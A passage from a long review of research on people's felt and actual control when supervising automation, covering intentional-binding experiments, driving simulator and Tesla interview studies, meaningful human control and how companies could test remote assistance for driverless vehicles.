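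The computer discarded 32 per cent of key presses at the shortest delay (100 milliseconds), 44 per cent at the middle one and 50 per cent at the longest. At the two longer delays, the students still rated their control higher with this hidden help than without it. At the shortest delay, the help made no difference. Only one student noticed the pattern. Wen and colleagues conclude that people who cannot easily connect each command with its result judge their control by how well they are doing.

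The students still had real influence, because the computer obeyed their useful commands. But the parallel with a vehicle check is close. A check that silently discards a worker's bad answers would improve the results the worker sees and could make them feel more in control.

Simply acknowledging a person's input may strengthen their feeling of control. Nakashima and Kumada (2022), in *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, asked people to stop a moving circle by pressing a key. In 86 per cent of trials the circle stopped automatically, whatever they pressed, and the researchers had told them to expect such trials. People still felt more control over the stop when the circle flashed as they pressed. The words "answer received" on a worker's screen might have the same effect.

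Good results also have a cumulative effect on people's sense of control. In a gambling task reported in *Sequential feedback influences the psychological and event-related potentials mechanism* (Xie, Pan and colleagues, 2025), it rose over a run of gains and then levelled off, while a run of losses steadily lowered it. Supervisors of reliable software see long runs of good results, most of which they did nothing to bring about.

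### Ratings and intentional binding

The simplest way to measure the feeling of control is to ask people to rate it after each trial, for example from 1 to 6 or from 1 to 9. This is quick and direct, but people may give the answer that makes them look good, and they may not judge their own feelings accurately. The question can also seem strange when nobody else could have pressed the key.

Intentional binding is an indirect alternative measure. People tend to perceive their own action and its effect as closer together in time than they were. Researchers usually treat a greater shortening of the perceived interval as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

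In the most common method, a person watches a clock hand that turns once every few seconds, presses a key, and hears a tone shortly afterwards. In some blocks of trials they report where the hand was when they pressed, and in others where it was when they heard the tone. In baseline blocks, they either press without causing a tone or hear a tone without pressing. *Decoding time from space*, a review of the clock method, explains that the press typically seems later, and the tone earlier, than in their respective baselines.

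binding = how much later the press seems + how much earlier the tone seems

*Freedom, choice, and the sense of agency* (Barlas and Obhi, 2013) provides figures that show how binding is calculated. When participants could press any of seven keys, they judged a press without a tone to be 58.2 milliseconds earlier than it was and a press that caused a tone to be 11.3 milliseconds early, a shift of 46.9 milliseconds towards the tone. They judged a tone on its own to be 117.4 milliseconds early and a tone they had caused to be 137.7 milliseconds early, a shift of 20.3 milliseconds towards the press. The binding is the sum of the two shifts, about 67 milliseconds, for a real gap of 200 milliseconds between press and tone.

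Researchers can also ask people to estimate the time between the press and its effect directly, without using a clock. This method is easier to run, but it cannot show whether the press or the effect seemed to shift in time, because it measures only the whole interval.

### More options and a stronger feeling

Barlas and Obhi tested whether freedom of choice affects binding. They analysed data from 23 students, who in different blocks could press one set key, any of three keys or any of seven. Every key produced the same tone.

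| Keys allowed | Shift of the press | Shift of the tone | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 23 ms later | 11 ms later | 12 ms |
| Three | 6 ms later | 24 ms earlier | 30 ms |
| Seven | 47 ms later | 20 ms earlier | 67 ms |

Binding rose more than fivefold from one key to seven, but the statistical results are much less impressive. Only the difference between seven keys and one was significant, and only on a one-tailed test, which assumes in advance that the effect can go in just one direction. The standardised size of that difference was about 0.42, which is small to moderate.

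When a press caused a tone, students judged the press to have happened 11 to 13 milliseconds early, regardless of how many keys they had. Also oddly, their judgements varied mainly in the baseline blocks, where the press caused nothing, from 19 milliseconds early with three keys to 58 with seven. The large shift in the judged time of the press with seven keys therefore comes almost entirely from blocks in which there was no effect for students to feel they controlled. The tone judgements are better evidence because all three conditions shared one baseline. These judgements differed between one key and several, but not between three and seven.

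Barlas and Kopp (2018), in *Action Choice and Outcome Congruency Independently Affect Intentional Binding*, used both measures. They analysed data from 22 people. On each trial, participants pressed a left, right, up or down key, with between one and four of the keys available. An arrow then appeared, and half the time, at random, it pointed the same way as the key. In 288 trials participants estimated the time between the press and the arrow, and in 96 others they rated their control over the arrow from 1 to 6.

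| | Average control rating | Average estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| One option | 3.32 | 432 ms |
| Two options | 3.50 | 419 ms |
| Three options | 3.70 | 413 ms |
| Four options | 3.87 | 407 ms |
| Arrow matched the key | 4.40 | 413 ms |
| Arrow did not match | 2.80 | 421 ms |

Barlas and Kopp report effect sizes as partial eta squared, the share of variation a factor explains after excluding variation explained by the other factors. The number of options had an effect size of 0.19 for ratings and 0.22 for estimated gaps. The effect size for whether the arrow matched was 0.61 for ratings but only 0.17 for gaps. A matching arrow raised the average rating by 1.6 points, about three times as much as going from one option to four. The two factors did not interact, so extra options raised ratings by about the same amount whether or not the arrow matched.

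Nobody could affect whether the arrow would match. People had a slight influence over which arrow appeared, since pressing left made a left arrow more likely than pressing another key did. But the random match affected the ratings most, which supports the idea that supervisors will feel in control when a vehicle does what they had in mind.

The real gaps averaged 300 milliseconds, so people overestimated them in every condition, but by less when they had more options. Because the study had no condition with involuntary movements, it shows that binding differed between conditions but not how much binding there was in any of them.

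Orders appear to weaken the feeling of control. Barlas and Kopp describe an experiment by Caspar and colleagues (2016) in which people either chose for themselves whether to harm another participant or did what the experimenter told them. Binding and the brain's response to the tone that followed were both weaker when people acted under orders. Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence*, add that people who gave the orders also had a weaker sense of agency than when they acted themselves.

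This could matter for Germany's technical supervisor, who usually has a duty to release the manoeuvre the vehicle proposes. A supervisor who thinks the law or the vehicle has already decided may hardly feel that the release is their own action. In the experiment, however, a person gave orders face to face, and a legal duty and an on-screen prompt may feel much less coercive.

### The illusion of control

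The best-known work on feeling in control without having influence is Langer's *The Illusion of Control* (1975), which defines the illusion as expecting a higher probability of personal success than the facts justify. In one of her experiments, people who had chosen their own lottery ticket wanted an average of 8.67 dollars to sell it, while people who had been given one wanted 1.96. In another, people received their ticket's details either over several days or all at once. Clark and Wohl (2021) report that 64 per cent of the first group refused to swap their ticket for one with an obviously better chance of winning, compared with 32 per cent of the second.

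Langer concluded that people treat chance outcomes as if they depended on skill when a situation offers choice, involvement, competition or familiarity. A control centre offers at least choice, involvement and familiarity, because a worker chooses between buttons, may answer several prompts about one manoeuvre, and knows the interface well.

The choice effect has not replicated well. Kühberger and colleagues tried to reproduce it four times in 1995 and failed each time, according to *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog. Klusowski, Small and Simmons ran the most thorough test, with 17 experiments and 10,825 people, in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (2021). They point out that Langer's participants may have liked the ticket they picked, or feared regretting the sale if it won, without believing that the ticket was more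 likely to win.

In the first nine experiments, people who chose lottery numbers or chocolates expected no better results than people who were assigned them. In a tenth, choosing made people bet more only when some numbers had better odds, so betting was a sensitive enough measure to reveal a real difference. Later experiments with identical boxes did find a small effect. With three boxes, for example, people who chose a box put their chance of winning at 35.6 per cent on average, while those who were assigned one put it at 32.1 per cent. But most people in these experiments gave the correct odds. A minority believed from the start that one box was luckier, and those of them who could choose picked that box.

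Klusowski and colleagues therefore give good reason to doubt that two buttons alone will make a worker think the taxi is more likely to do the right thing. Their result does not contradict Barlas and Kopp's, because expecting success is different from feeling in control. For example, a passenger on a good airline expects to arrive safely without feeling in control of the plane.

Another early finding has replicated better. Langer and Roth found that people who won early in a rigged guessing game thought they were better at predicting the results. FORRT's replication record, *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, lists one successful replication with a smaller effect than expected and one with mixed results. A new assistant whose first week goes smoothly may similarly overrate their own part in it.

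### What binding measures

Binding became popular because it seemed specific to voluntary action. In the original experiments, when a magnetic pulse to the brain moved a person's finger, the movement and the tone seemed further apart in time instead of closer together.

Critics reply that binding may reflect the belief that one event caused another, regardless of who or what acted. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* cites studies that found comparable binding without intended actions or effects, and argues that the early experiments had methodological flaws. Where intention did matter, its effect was fairly small. On this view, the magnetic pulse made the two events seem further apart in time because people did not believe the twitch caused the tone.

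Binding also disappeared when researchers led people to believe that their key press had not caused the tone, according to *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling*. This finding cannot settle the dispute, because people who think they did not cause the tone also have no reason to feel agency over it.

The clock is another source of doubt. In Barlas and Obhi's experiment, the hand took 2.5 seconds to go round 60 positions, or about 42 milliseconds per position, so the 12 milliseconds of binding with one key was less than a third of a position. Averaging over many trials can detect shifts smaller than the marks on the dial, but if people consistently read the hand slightly early or late in one type of block, the error would look just like binding. The clock's speed and markings, the order of the blocks, and how closely people watch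 the hand could therefore all affect the result.

The strongest reply is *Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, 2025), which combined 75 published studies. The shifts of the action and the outcome were both larger for more voluntary actions. The outcome shift also depended on the delay, on whether the outcome was pleasant, and on whether people saw or heard it. Patrick Haggard, who helped introduce the measure, co-wrote the analysis, though its results partly support both sides. A separate analysis, described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, found binding when people only watched someone else act, but less than for their own actions.

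Binding therefore probably responds to voluntary action, but also to other things. If binding fell after a change to a supervisor's screen, the supervisor might feel less like the author of the answer, or might see a weaker connection between the answer and the vehicle. Researchers can ask supervisors to rate these two things separately. Those who use binding would do well to collect such ratings too, and to keep delays and outcomes the same across the conditions they compare.

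Neither measure shows actual influence, because neither records what would have happened if the person had acted differently. In Barlas and Obhi's experiment, binding grew even though all seven keys produced the same tone. Wen and colleagues found higher ratings when the computer discarded up to half of the commands. Low scores don't show a lack of influence either, since a worker who never sees the result of an answer may report no control over it.

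### From key presses to vehicles

These experiments differ from supervision most obviously in timing. The tones and arrows followed within half a second, whereas a taxi may take many seconds to respond, or never visibly do so. Even within half a second, the length of the delay changed the results. Barlas and Kopp found that extra options shortened participants' estimates of the gap when it was really 300 or 500 milliseconds, but not when it was 100. It is not safe to assume the same pattern for a taxi that pulls out 20 seconds after a click.

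In the laboratory, a key press is usually the only cause of the tone, whereas a taxi's movement depends on the worker, the software, the van's driver and the oncoming traffic, and the worker may not know which of them caused it. Wen and colleagues' task is closer to supervision because people and software jointly steered the dot, but it is still more like driving than like the work of an assistant who sends one answer and moves on.

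An abstract in the Bial Foundation's *Did you know the control you feel influences your action* notes that neutral tones and lights lack motivational and social significance. A remote assistant's click, by contrast, can put a cyclist at risk, and Waymo's assistants lose their certification after a mistake. Remote assistants may therefore feel differently about their actions, and when something has gone wrong, they also have a reason to report less control than they felt.

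The experiments on the number of options are especially hard to apply to workers supervising taxis. In the experiments, no key was wrong, so people could pick any of seven without thinking, and Barlas and Kopp's participants took no longer to respond with four options than with one. A worker has to consider each extra button on the screen and might choose the wrong one. If ease of choosing strengthens the feeling of control, a longer menu could make a worker feel less in control, even if it gave them more influence over the taxi.

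## How automation changes the feeling of control

Some automation takes over whole steps, such as deciding where to turn. Other automation leaves every step to the person but subtly corrects the result. People can lose a similar amount of influence either way, but they notice the first kind of loss much more readily.

### When the system takes over whole steps

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, tested 13 people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA who had no particular expertise in flying. Participants watched a simulated aircraft follow a set route until another aircraft appeared in its way. The system always detected the conflict. The remaining tasks were choosing a new heading, entering it with a scroll wheel, and pressing a button to carry it out. The researchers handed these three tasks to the system one at a time.

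| Setting | Chooses the heading | Enters it | Presses the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person | Person | Person |
| 2 | System | Person | Person |
| 3 | System | System | Person |
| 4 | System | System | System |

Participants completed nine trials in each setting and then rated, from 0 to 3, how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. The ratings fell at every step from setting 1 to setting 4. After each trial, participants also estimated the time between the button press and a message about whether the conflict was over. These estimates grew longer at every step, which Berberian and colleagues interpret as weaker intentional binding and therefore a weaker sense of agency.

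Setting 3 is the closest to the job of a remote worker who approves a vehicle's plan. As in setting 1, the aircraft did not turn until the person pressed the button, but people felt less like the cause of the turn. They also had less influence, since they could no longer affect the heading, so in this experiment the feeling of control matched people's actual influence fairly well.

The experiment was small, and each person gave only one rating per setting. Berberian and colleagues report an average correlation of −0.84 between the ratings and the time estimates. This is weaker evidence that binding measures the feeling of control than it appears, because each person's correlation rests on four points, and any two measures that change steadily with automation will correlate strongly across four settings. The time estimates differed reliably between settings when the real delay was 1.5 or 2.25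 seconds but not when it was 0.75 seconds, whereas earlier work had mostly found weaker binding at longer delays. Berberian and colleagues suggest that the best delay depends on how quickly people expect a machine to respond, which would help research on vehicles if it holds up.

### When the system improves what the person does

Nine years later, Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, found a very different pattern. In each of two experiments, 30 people used a joystick to keep a cursor at the centre of a bar that moved unpredictably from side to side on a screen. The computer secretly reduced their errors by a fixed percentage. At 33 per cent automation, a cursor that would have been 90 pixels from the centre appeared about 60 pixels away.

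cursor shown = automation × centre of bar + (1 − automation) × position set by joystick

The formula is the same as for shared steering, with λ equal to 1 minus the level of automation. After each trial, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much control they felt they had over the cursor.

| Automation | Cursor movement for a joystick input of 10 pixels | Rated control compared with no automation |
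|---|---|---|
| 33% | 6.7 pixels | Higher |
| 66% | 3.4 pixels | No significant difference |
| 80% | 2 pixels | No significant difference |
| 85% | 1.5 pixels | No significant difference |
| 90% | 1 pixel | No significant difference |
| 95% | 0.5 pixels | Lower |
| 100% | 0 pixels | Lower |

Ueda and colleagues say in their abstract that the sense of agency increases with automation and begins to decline above 90 per cent. In their detailed results, however, rated control was significantly higher than under manual control only at 33 per cent automation, and it had levelled off well before 90 per cent. People with only a tenth of their normal influence reported about as much control as people with all of it, although the sample size was chosen to detect medium-sized differences and the study could have missed a small one.

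Participants' ratings of their own performance stayed high under full automation, even as their control ratings dropped. They could evidently see that the cursor was doing well and no longer feel responsible for it. Ueda and colleagues use the comparator model to argue that people felt less control under heavy automation because the cursor followed the bar much better than their own hand movements could account for. With less automation, they suggest, this mismatch was harder to detect, and good performance made people feel in control.

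*Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance* (Wen, Yun and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result from a driving simulator experiment with 19 men who held Japanese driving licences. Each drove at about 60 km/h until another vehicle cut in 30 metres ahead and abruptly slowed to either 46.8 or 28.8 km/h. In half of the 40 trials, an assistance system began braking a tenth of a second later, whether or not the driver touched the pedal, and helped for up to four seconds. The researchers did not tell the drivers about the assistance.

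In pilot tests, drivers had needed about 0.7 seconds to reach the brake. The system reacted 0.6 seconds sooner, and a car at 60 km/h covers 10 metres in that time, so the assistance made a difference to the most urgent part of the manoeuvre. Yet drivers rated their control over the car's speed almost the same with and without it, averaging above 5.1 out of 7 in every condition. They also thought they had driven better with the assistance. With it, they held a steadier speed afterwards, but their distance to the car in front was not significantly steadier.

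These drivers rated their control as unchanged and took credit for the improvement. The assistance did what they were about to do, only sooner and more smoothly. Wen and colleagues deliberately left out any condition in which the system worked against the driver, so the experiment doesn't test whether the drivers still felt in control because the system matched their intentions. They may not have noticed the braking. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, driving assistance did reduce the sense of agency.

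### Why the feeling fell in one experiment and not in the others

The amount of automation alone cannot explain the difference. The aircraft participants felt less in control as soon as the system chose the heading, although they still had two of the three jobs. The joystick participants lost nine tenths of their influence without reporting a clear loss of control.

One likely reason is that the aircraft system made its contribution obvious. In setting 2, the display showed a heading the person had not chosen, and in setting 3, the person could see that they no longer had to use the scroll wheel. The joystick participants kept making the same movements at every level, and each movement still seemed to have an effect. They also saw their performance improve from moment to moment, whereas the aircraft participants saw only a message at the end.

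Hiding the computer's assistance may have helped strengthen the feeling of control, but it does not seem to be essential. Ueda and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Inoue, Takeda and Kimura that repeated the dot-steering task in which the computer discarded unhelpful key presses. The assistance strengthened people's feeling of control even though they knew about it.

The two studies also asked different questions. Berberian and colleagues asked whether people had caused a manoeuvre, while Ueda and colleagues asked whether the cursor was under their control. Someone who approves a turn chosen by a computer could reasonably give a low answer to the first question and a higher one to the second.

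The later work therefore confirms the 2012 finding that people feel much less control when the system does everything. It limits the finding that every increase in automation reduces the feeling of control, which may not happen if people keep acting and the results look good.

This difference matters for the two main kinds of supervisor. A driver who shares a steering wheel with software is much like the joystick participants and could easily fail to notice how little their steering contributes. A remote assistant who approves manoeuvres is closer to setting 3 and may well feel less like the cause of what follows, even when the vehicle would not have moved without the approval.

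### Feeling responsible for an automatic stop

People can feel some control over a stop that they know may be automatic. Nakashima and Kumada (2020), in *Explicit Sense of Agency in an Automatic Control Situation*, asked 27 people to stop a moving circle by pressing a key. In three quarters of the trials, the circle stopped by itself, regardless of the key press. The researchers had told participants that this would happen in some trials, but not in which ones. Participants rated from 1 to 100 how strongly they felt that they had stopped the circle themselves.

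The experiment varied two features of ordinary braking. Sometimes the screen showed a square in which to stop the circle, and sometimes people could stop it anywhere. The circle also either halted at once or slowed gradually before stopping. The visible target and the gradual stop each raised the ratings when the stop was automatic, but lowered them when the person had stopped the circle.

With both features present, the difference between the ratings for real and automatic control was no longer statistically significant. Nakashima and Kumada recommend the two features as possible ways to preserve the sense of agency under automation. The result could equally be a warning, because the features made people worse at telling their own braking from the computer's, and a car that slows gradually towards a stop line has both.

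Several of these researchers want automation to preserve the feeling of control because they hope it will keep people involved. They worry about the "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which operators who no longer actively control a system are slow to notice a failure and take over. This hope is reasonable, but none of the experiments described so far tested it. The experiments measured how people felt while the automation worked, but did not include switching it off to see how well people coped.

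Some of Ueda and colleagues' data suggest the opposite. In their examples from one participant, the joystick movements strayed further from the bar as automation increased, although the visible cursor stayed close to it. If the assistance had suddenly stopped when automation was at 90 per cent, an error hidden by the computer would have appeared ten times as large, and the participant might have felt in control until that moment.

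Wen and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Fu and colleagues on failures of automatic emergency braking. Drivers whose system missed half of the potential collisions stayed the most engaged and finished the course without crashing. Many drivers with more sensitive systems crashed because they responded too late to a danger the system had not detected. The result shows that reliable help can leave drivers less ready to act, though making a braking system worse on purpose would be a poor remedy, as Wen and colleagues also argue.

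### Meaningful human control

If a person can feel in control, or formally be in control, without being able to do anything useful, researchers need another standard for judging human control of automated vehicles. One candidate is meaningful human control, an idea that began in debates about autonomous weapons. Its supporters argue that people should keep enough control over automated systems to remain morally responsible for what those systems do. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for it in 2018.

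The first condition, tracking, requires a system's behavior to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. Suppose the worker helping the taxi past the delivery van has seen a child step behind the van. With respect to the worker, the taxi meets this condition if it would wait for that reason. The relevant people may also include engineers, regulators and the public, whose reasons reach the taxi through its design and the traffic laws it follows. A taxi could therefore respond to the reasons for caution behind traffic laws without responding to the worker's.

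The second condition, tracing, requires that the system's actions can be traced to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for it. Recording a worker's name in a log is not enough. If the worker doesn't know that the vehicle check may turn "pass" into waiting, or what the check can miss, there may be no one who meets the condition, even though the company can still blame the worker.

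Tracking is related to actual influence, since both concern what the vehicle would do if something about the person were different. But the two differ, because random button presses can influence a taxi without giving it reasons, and a taxi can respond to its designers' reasons when nobody is pressing anything. Neither condition includes the perceived control of the person at the screen. That perception matters indirectly, because someone who misunderstands their own role will struggle to accept responsibility in an informed way.

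It is difficult to decide whose reasons count when they conflict. A driver in a hurry has reasons for the car to go faster, while a regulator has reasons to limit its speed, and the car cannot follow both. The two conditions help describe this conflict but do not resolve it.

### Shared and traded control in the same simulator

George and colleagues tried to measure meaningful human control from the driver's point of view, using a simulator experiment in which drivers could steer but not brake. Participants aged 23 to 36 wore virtual reality headsets and supervised a car as it overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road. Each person first drove manually and then completed eight automated trials, four with traded control and four with shared control. In every automated trial, the system steered towards a motorcycle without warning, as if failing to detect it.

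After each trial, drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including that they had enough control, that the car understood their intentions and that they felt responsible. The researchers compared these ratings with how the drivers steered.

Under shared control, drivers reacted sooner to the failure, used less force and kept a longer time to collision with the motorcycle. They also tended to rate their control as more sufficient. Several mentioned that they could easily override the system or that they always had access to the wheel. Force in the wrong direction bothered people and made control seem to be taken away instead of shared. The steering systems were deliberately simple, so the results do not show that shared control is generally better.

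George and colleagues found that slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of sufficient control, after allowing for the control mode and the other measures of steering. They had predicted that drivers who reacted faster would feel more in control.

They consider complacency as an explanation, since drivers who felt in control may have relaxed and reacted late. They think the comparison between modes counts against it, because drivers using shared control felt more in control and also reacted faster. But this doesn't rule out complacency, because shared control could speed up everyone's reactions even if drivers who felt more in control still reacted later than others using the same mode.

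They also suggest that a late reaction needs a bigger correction, which feels more like control. This is plausible because drivers gave the rating after the trial, so it partly reflects how the swerve felt and not just how they had felt before it. Someone who wrenches the wheel at the last moment and misses the motorcycle may feel afterwards that they had a lot of control, although an earlier, gentler movement would have been safer.

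The finding could also be due to chance. George and colleagues tested 15 predictions about how the ratings would relate to steering, and confirmed one. The result for reaction time had a p-value of 0.014, above the threshold of about 0.003 that a simple correction for 15 tests requires. Another experiment should test the finding before it is treated as a rule about drivers.

The one confirmed prediction has stronger support, with a p-value of about 0.001. Drivers were less likely to say that the car understood them when they and the system pushed the wheel in opposite directions. The car understood nothing about them, since it followed a path the researchers had recorded in advance and never adapted to the driver. Drivers felt understood when the car's steering happened to match their own. A high score on that statement is therefore poor evidence for tracking, which requires a car to respond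 when the driver's reasons change.

An exploratory analysis found that the further the car departed from the system's intended path, the less drivers felt they had sufficient control. Large departures presumably came largely from the drivers' own steering, so the drivers who changed the car's course the most may have felt the least in control of it. These drivers may have been struggling with the system, or just steering badly. This result also makes it harder to use drivers' ratings of control as a measure of their influence.

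*Examining Drivers' Sense of Agency When Operating Level 3 Automated Vehicles* (2026) describes a simulator study, with 33 participants, of cars that decide when to hand over the driving. The study examines how changes of control affect drivers' sense of agency, perceived danger and trust, and whether drivers agree with the car's handover decisions. The question about agreement is useful because a driver who takes the wheel gains influence, but may feel that the car has imposed the task on them if they think the handover was unnecessary.

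### Knowing which mode is active

Drivers also have to know which driving tasks they are currently responsible for. Mode awareness is knowing which levels of automation a car offers and which one is active. Mode confusion occurs when a driver acts as if a different mode were active, for example by looking away from the road because they think a Level 2 system does not need supervision.

Novakazi, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *Who's in charge?*, studied this with 20 drivers on public roads around San Francisco in June 2019. The car appeared to have both a Level 2 and a Level 4 system. In the Level 4 mode, a test driver hidden in the back seat drove the car, a technique known as "Wizard of Oz". Before the drive, which lasted about 90 minutes, participants received written and spoken explanations of both modes and of their responsibility in each.

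Only two of the 20 participants correctly understood that they were responsible at Level 2 and the vehicle was responsible at Level 4. Most felt responsible in both modes, so they erred mainly by taking on too much responsibility at Level 4. Passengers who watch the road unnecessarily lose some of the benefit of the technology, but this is less dangerous than the opposite error at Level 2, where a driver who stops watching may cause a crash.

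Participants also showed signs of the more dangerous mistake. Some thought the Level 2 steering was so good that they did not need to intervene. Some felt that they were sharing control with the car or competing with it, and that its steering encouraged them to disengage. Many overlooked the hands-on-wheel icon until an audible warning sounded. They had trouble judging how much of the driving the car was doing, even though they knew which button they had pressed.

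At Level 4 the steering wheel locked, and most drivers recognised that the system had high or full control. Many still felt responsible. Ten mentioned being in the driver's seat, and four mentioned that they could switch the system on or off. Novakazi and colleagues conclude that perceived control influences the feeling of responsibility, but these drivers show that people can feel responsible for a car they believe the system controls. Researchers therefore cannot measure perceived control by asking only about responsibility.

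The participants were using the systems for the first time, and laws such as Germany's Level 3 rules give drivers good reason to be cautious about denying responsibility. Someone who says the person in the driver's seat is always responsible may have misunderstood one mode but still be following a sensible general rule.

Drivers also form their own theories about how a car's software works and when it will hand back control. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026) is an interview study of these "folk theories". One participant had never known the car to return control without a reason. Others worried that it might do so just before a bend, when a driver relying on it was not paying attention.

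The third kind of takeover was accidental. A driver has to keep some pressure on the steering wheel to show that they are there, but if they flinch and grab it, the car treats this as taking over. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* attributes the problem to software that recognises only two states, engaged and disengaged, while people's handling of a wheel varies continuously. The driver has gained formal and actual control through a reflex, and may need a moment to realise it. In Level 3 cars, the steering threshold in Regulation No. 157 should prevent most accidental takeovers.

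### Responsible but less alert

Longer experience does not seem to solve the problem. In *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) analysed 99 interviews with Tesla drivers who used Autopilot, Full Self-Driving Beta or both. These were Level 2 systems, but Autopilot was mostly for keeping lane and speed on main roads, while the Beta software also handled turns and junctions.

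In the interviews, the drivers who discussed responsibility accepted it. One said, "The responsibility is definitely mine." Drivers varied more in how they described holding the wheel, with 39 mentioning both hands and 13 mentioning one. The wheel's sensor could not detect whether drivers were watching the road. Some rested a hand on the wheel just heavily enough for the sensor to detect it, and one described jiggling the wheel whenever the car issued a prompt.

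Many drivers said they were less alert and less ready to intervene with Autopilot than with the Beta software. They trusted Autopilot more, especially on quiet or familiar highways, and expected the Beta software to make mistakes. Their formal role was the same with both systems. The better a system seemed to work, the less some of them did to stay ready for a failure, although they still believed they were responsible.

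Other drivers reported the opposite effect, saying that automation freed them from small steering corrections and let them look further ahead or check their mirrors more often. Both accounts could be true of different drivers or different moments. Interviews cannot establish which is more common, and drivers who enjoy a system have a motive to believe that it makes them more attentive.

Suryana and colleagues also used the interviews to assess tracking. They compared drivers' descriptions of four safety features with Tesla's description of how the features should work, and noted whether the drivers felt safe. Sometimes a feature worked as Tesla described but not as the driver expected. One driver complained that the car braked hard for a vehicle turning across its path some 200 metres ahead, even though that vehicle would easily have cleared the road in time. The system had responded to a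 possible collision, but the hard braking made the driver worry about being hit from behind.

A weakness of their test of tracing is that it considered only the driver, because Tesla's own instructions treat the driver as the responsible person. They did go beyond those instructions by checking whether drivers knew the rules, could take corrective action and accepted responsibility. But an investigator concerned about moral crumple zones would also ask whether engineers or managers understood the system better and had more power to prevent its failures.

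Suryana and colleagues recruited mainly through online groups for Tesla enthusiasts, and Tesla had chosen the Beta users partly for their safety scores. The interviewees were probably more interested in the technology than most drivers and had reason to present themselves as careful. Their admissions of inattention are therefore more informative than their claims to be careful, but the numbers can't be used to estimate how common either behavior is.

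### Too much control and too little

There is now fairly good evidence that people can feel more control than they have in tasks where they act continuously. The joystick and automatic-stop experiments show this effect in different tasks, and the braking experiment shows that drivers' real influence can fall without their reporting a loss. In all three, the help produced good or expected results. The danger would come when the help ended, because people would then discover how much it had contributed to their performance.

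It is less clear whether this happens to supervisors of real vehicles. The drivers in the Tesla interviews who relaxed on Autopilot while feeling sure that they could step in may be an example. But they may have misjudged the car more than themselves. George McGee's mistake in the *Benavides* case, for example, was trusting the system too much, which is different from feeling too much in control. Someone who feels no control at all could make the same mistake.

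People who feel too little control might fail to use the control they have. In *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019) argue that drivers who lose their sense of agency may treat a Level 2 system as if it were Level 3. They cite an experiment by Victor and colleagues in which the car's reminders got people to look at the road and hold the wheel, yet some still failed to prevent a crash. Wen and colleagues conclude that engagement depends on what drivers are thinking as well as where they look.

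That conclusion is sound, but the experiment does not show that a weak sense of agency caused the crashes. Victor and colleagues described an "expectation mismatch", in which drivers were looking at the threat but wrongly predicted what would happen. A driver who expects the car to steer around an obstacle has no reason to intervene, however much control they feel they have.

The aircraft experiment suggests that remote assistants approving a vehicle's plan may be more likely to feel too little control than too much. A person who regards an approval as a formality may look less carefully at the scene, even when the vehicle will not move without that approval. But participants in that experiment watched a single aircraft and saw the result of every approval within about two seconds. An assistant responsible for many vehicles who never learns what happened could feel even less control, or start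 to assume that every vehicle had followed the advice. No experiment in this group tests either possibility.

Raising or lowering the feeling of control is therefore a poor aim in itself. The joystick participants at 90 per cent automation would not have been safer if they had felt more in control, and the drivers who felt responsible at Level 4 did not need more responsibility. Both groups misunderstood their particular situation. The joystick participants misjudged how much their hand movements mattered, and the drivers were mistaken about which mode had taken over the driving.

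### What ratings and simulators miss

Researchers have usually asked only one question about control in each experiment, but "Did you cause the manoeuvre?", "Was the cursor under your control?" and "Did you have sufficient control?" are not equivalent, because they prompt different comparisons. The answer to the last also depends on how much control a person thinks would have been enough, so someone who wanted to do very little might be satisfied with very little influence.

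The design of an experiment can also affect people's ratings. Wen and colleagues point out that participants who notice several conditions tend to rate them differently, even when they feel much the same. The aircraft study is vulnerable to this because participants could see their jobs change between settings. The joystick and braking studies avoid most of the problem because the assistance was secret, but drivers of real cars generally know that assistance is on.

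A rating also interrupts the task or comes after it, and one number has to summarise everything that happened. In George and colleagues' experiment, a trial lasted about 103 seconds and included calm driving, several overtaking manoeuvres and a sudden failure. Recording the brain's electrical activity could track changes during the drive without questioning the driver. However, the signals linked to the sense of agency also change with attention and preparation for movement, so researchers cannot yet use them to identify what a particular driver feels.

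The simulators had no physical motion or real danger. Wen and colleagues note that their drivers relied mainly on vision and probably felt less urgency than they would have on a road. Novakazi and colleagues used real traffic, but a human drove their Level 4 car, and that driver's smooth or hesitant steering may have affected how much participants trusted the "system".

The biggest difference between the simulator study and driving a Tesla may be how often the automation fails. George and colleagues' participants knew that the automation might cause a collision, and it tried to steer them into a motorcycle in all eight automated trials, which took about 14 minutes in total. A Tesla driver may spend months on the same motorway without a serious failure. A simulator session is too short to give participants the experience that makes such a driver relax.

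## How to design and test supervision

Companies that run driverless vehicles already keep many of the records needed to measure how much their remote assistants influence the driving. May Mobility saves every proposal an assistant makes in the vehicle's log and records assistants' screens, and Tesla and Zoox also log what their assistants send. But a log of what assistants send does not show whether a different message would have changed anything, or whether the assistant knew if it would.

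### Finding a mismatch

A company could find out in five steps:

1. List everything the vehicle could feasibly do in each kind of situation.
2. Compare the list with the menu.
3. Log whether the vehicle used, changed or rejected each answer, or received it too late.
4. Replay the session in simulation with a different answer.
5. Ask assistants what effect they think their answers had.

A good starting point for the first list is Wolf and colleagues' diagram of the driving-related actions open to a remote operator, from activating a parked vehicle to choosing an alternative manoeuvre. Engineers who work from memory instead may list only the actions they have already built. The diagram leaves out functions such as the horn, which engineers would have to add. They should also base the list on a moment before the vehicle stopped, so that it includes options the vehicle has since lost.

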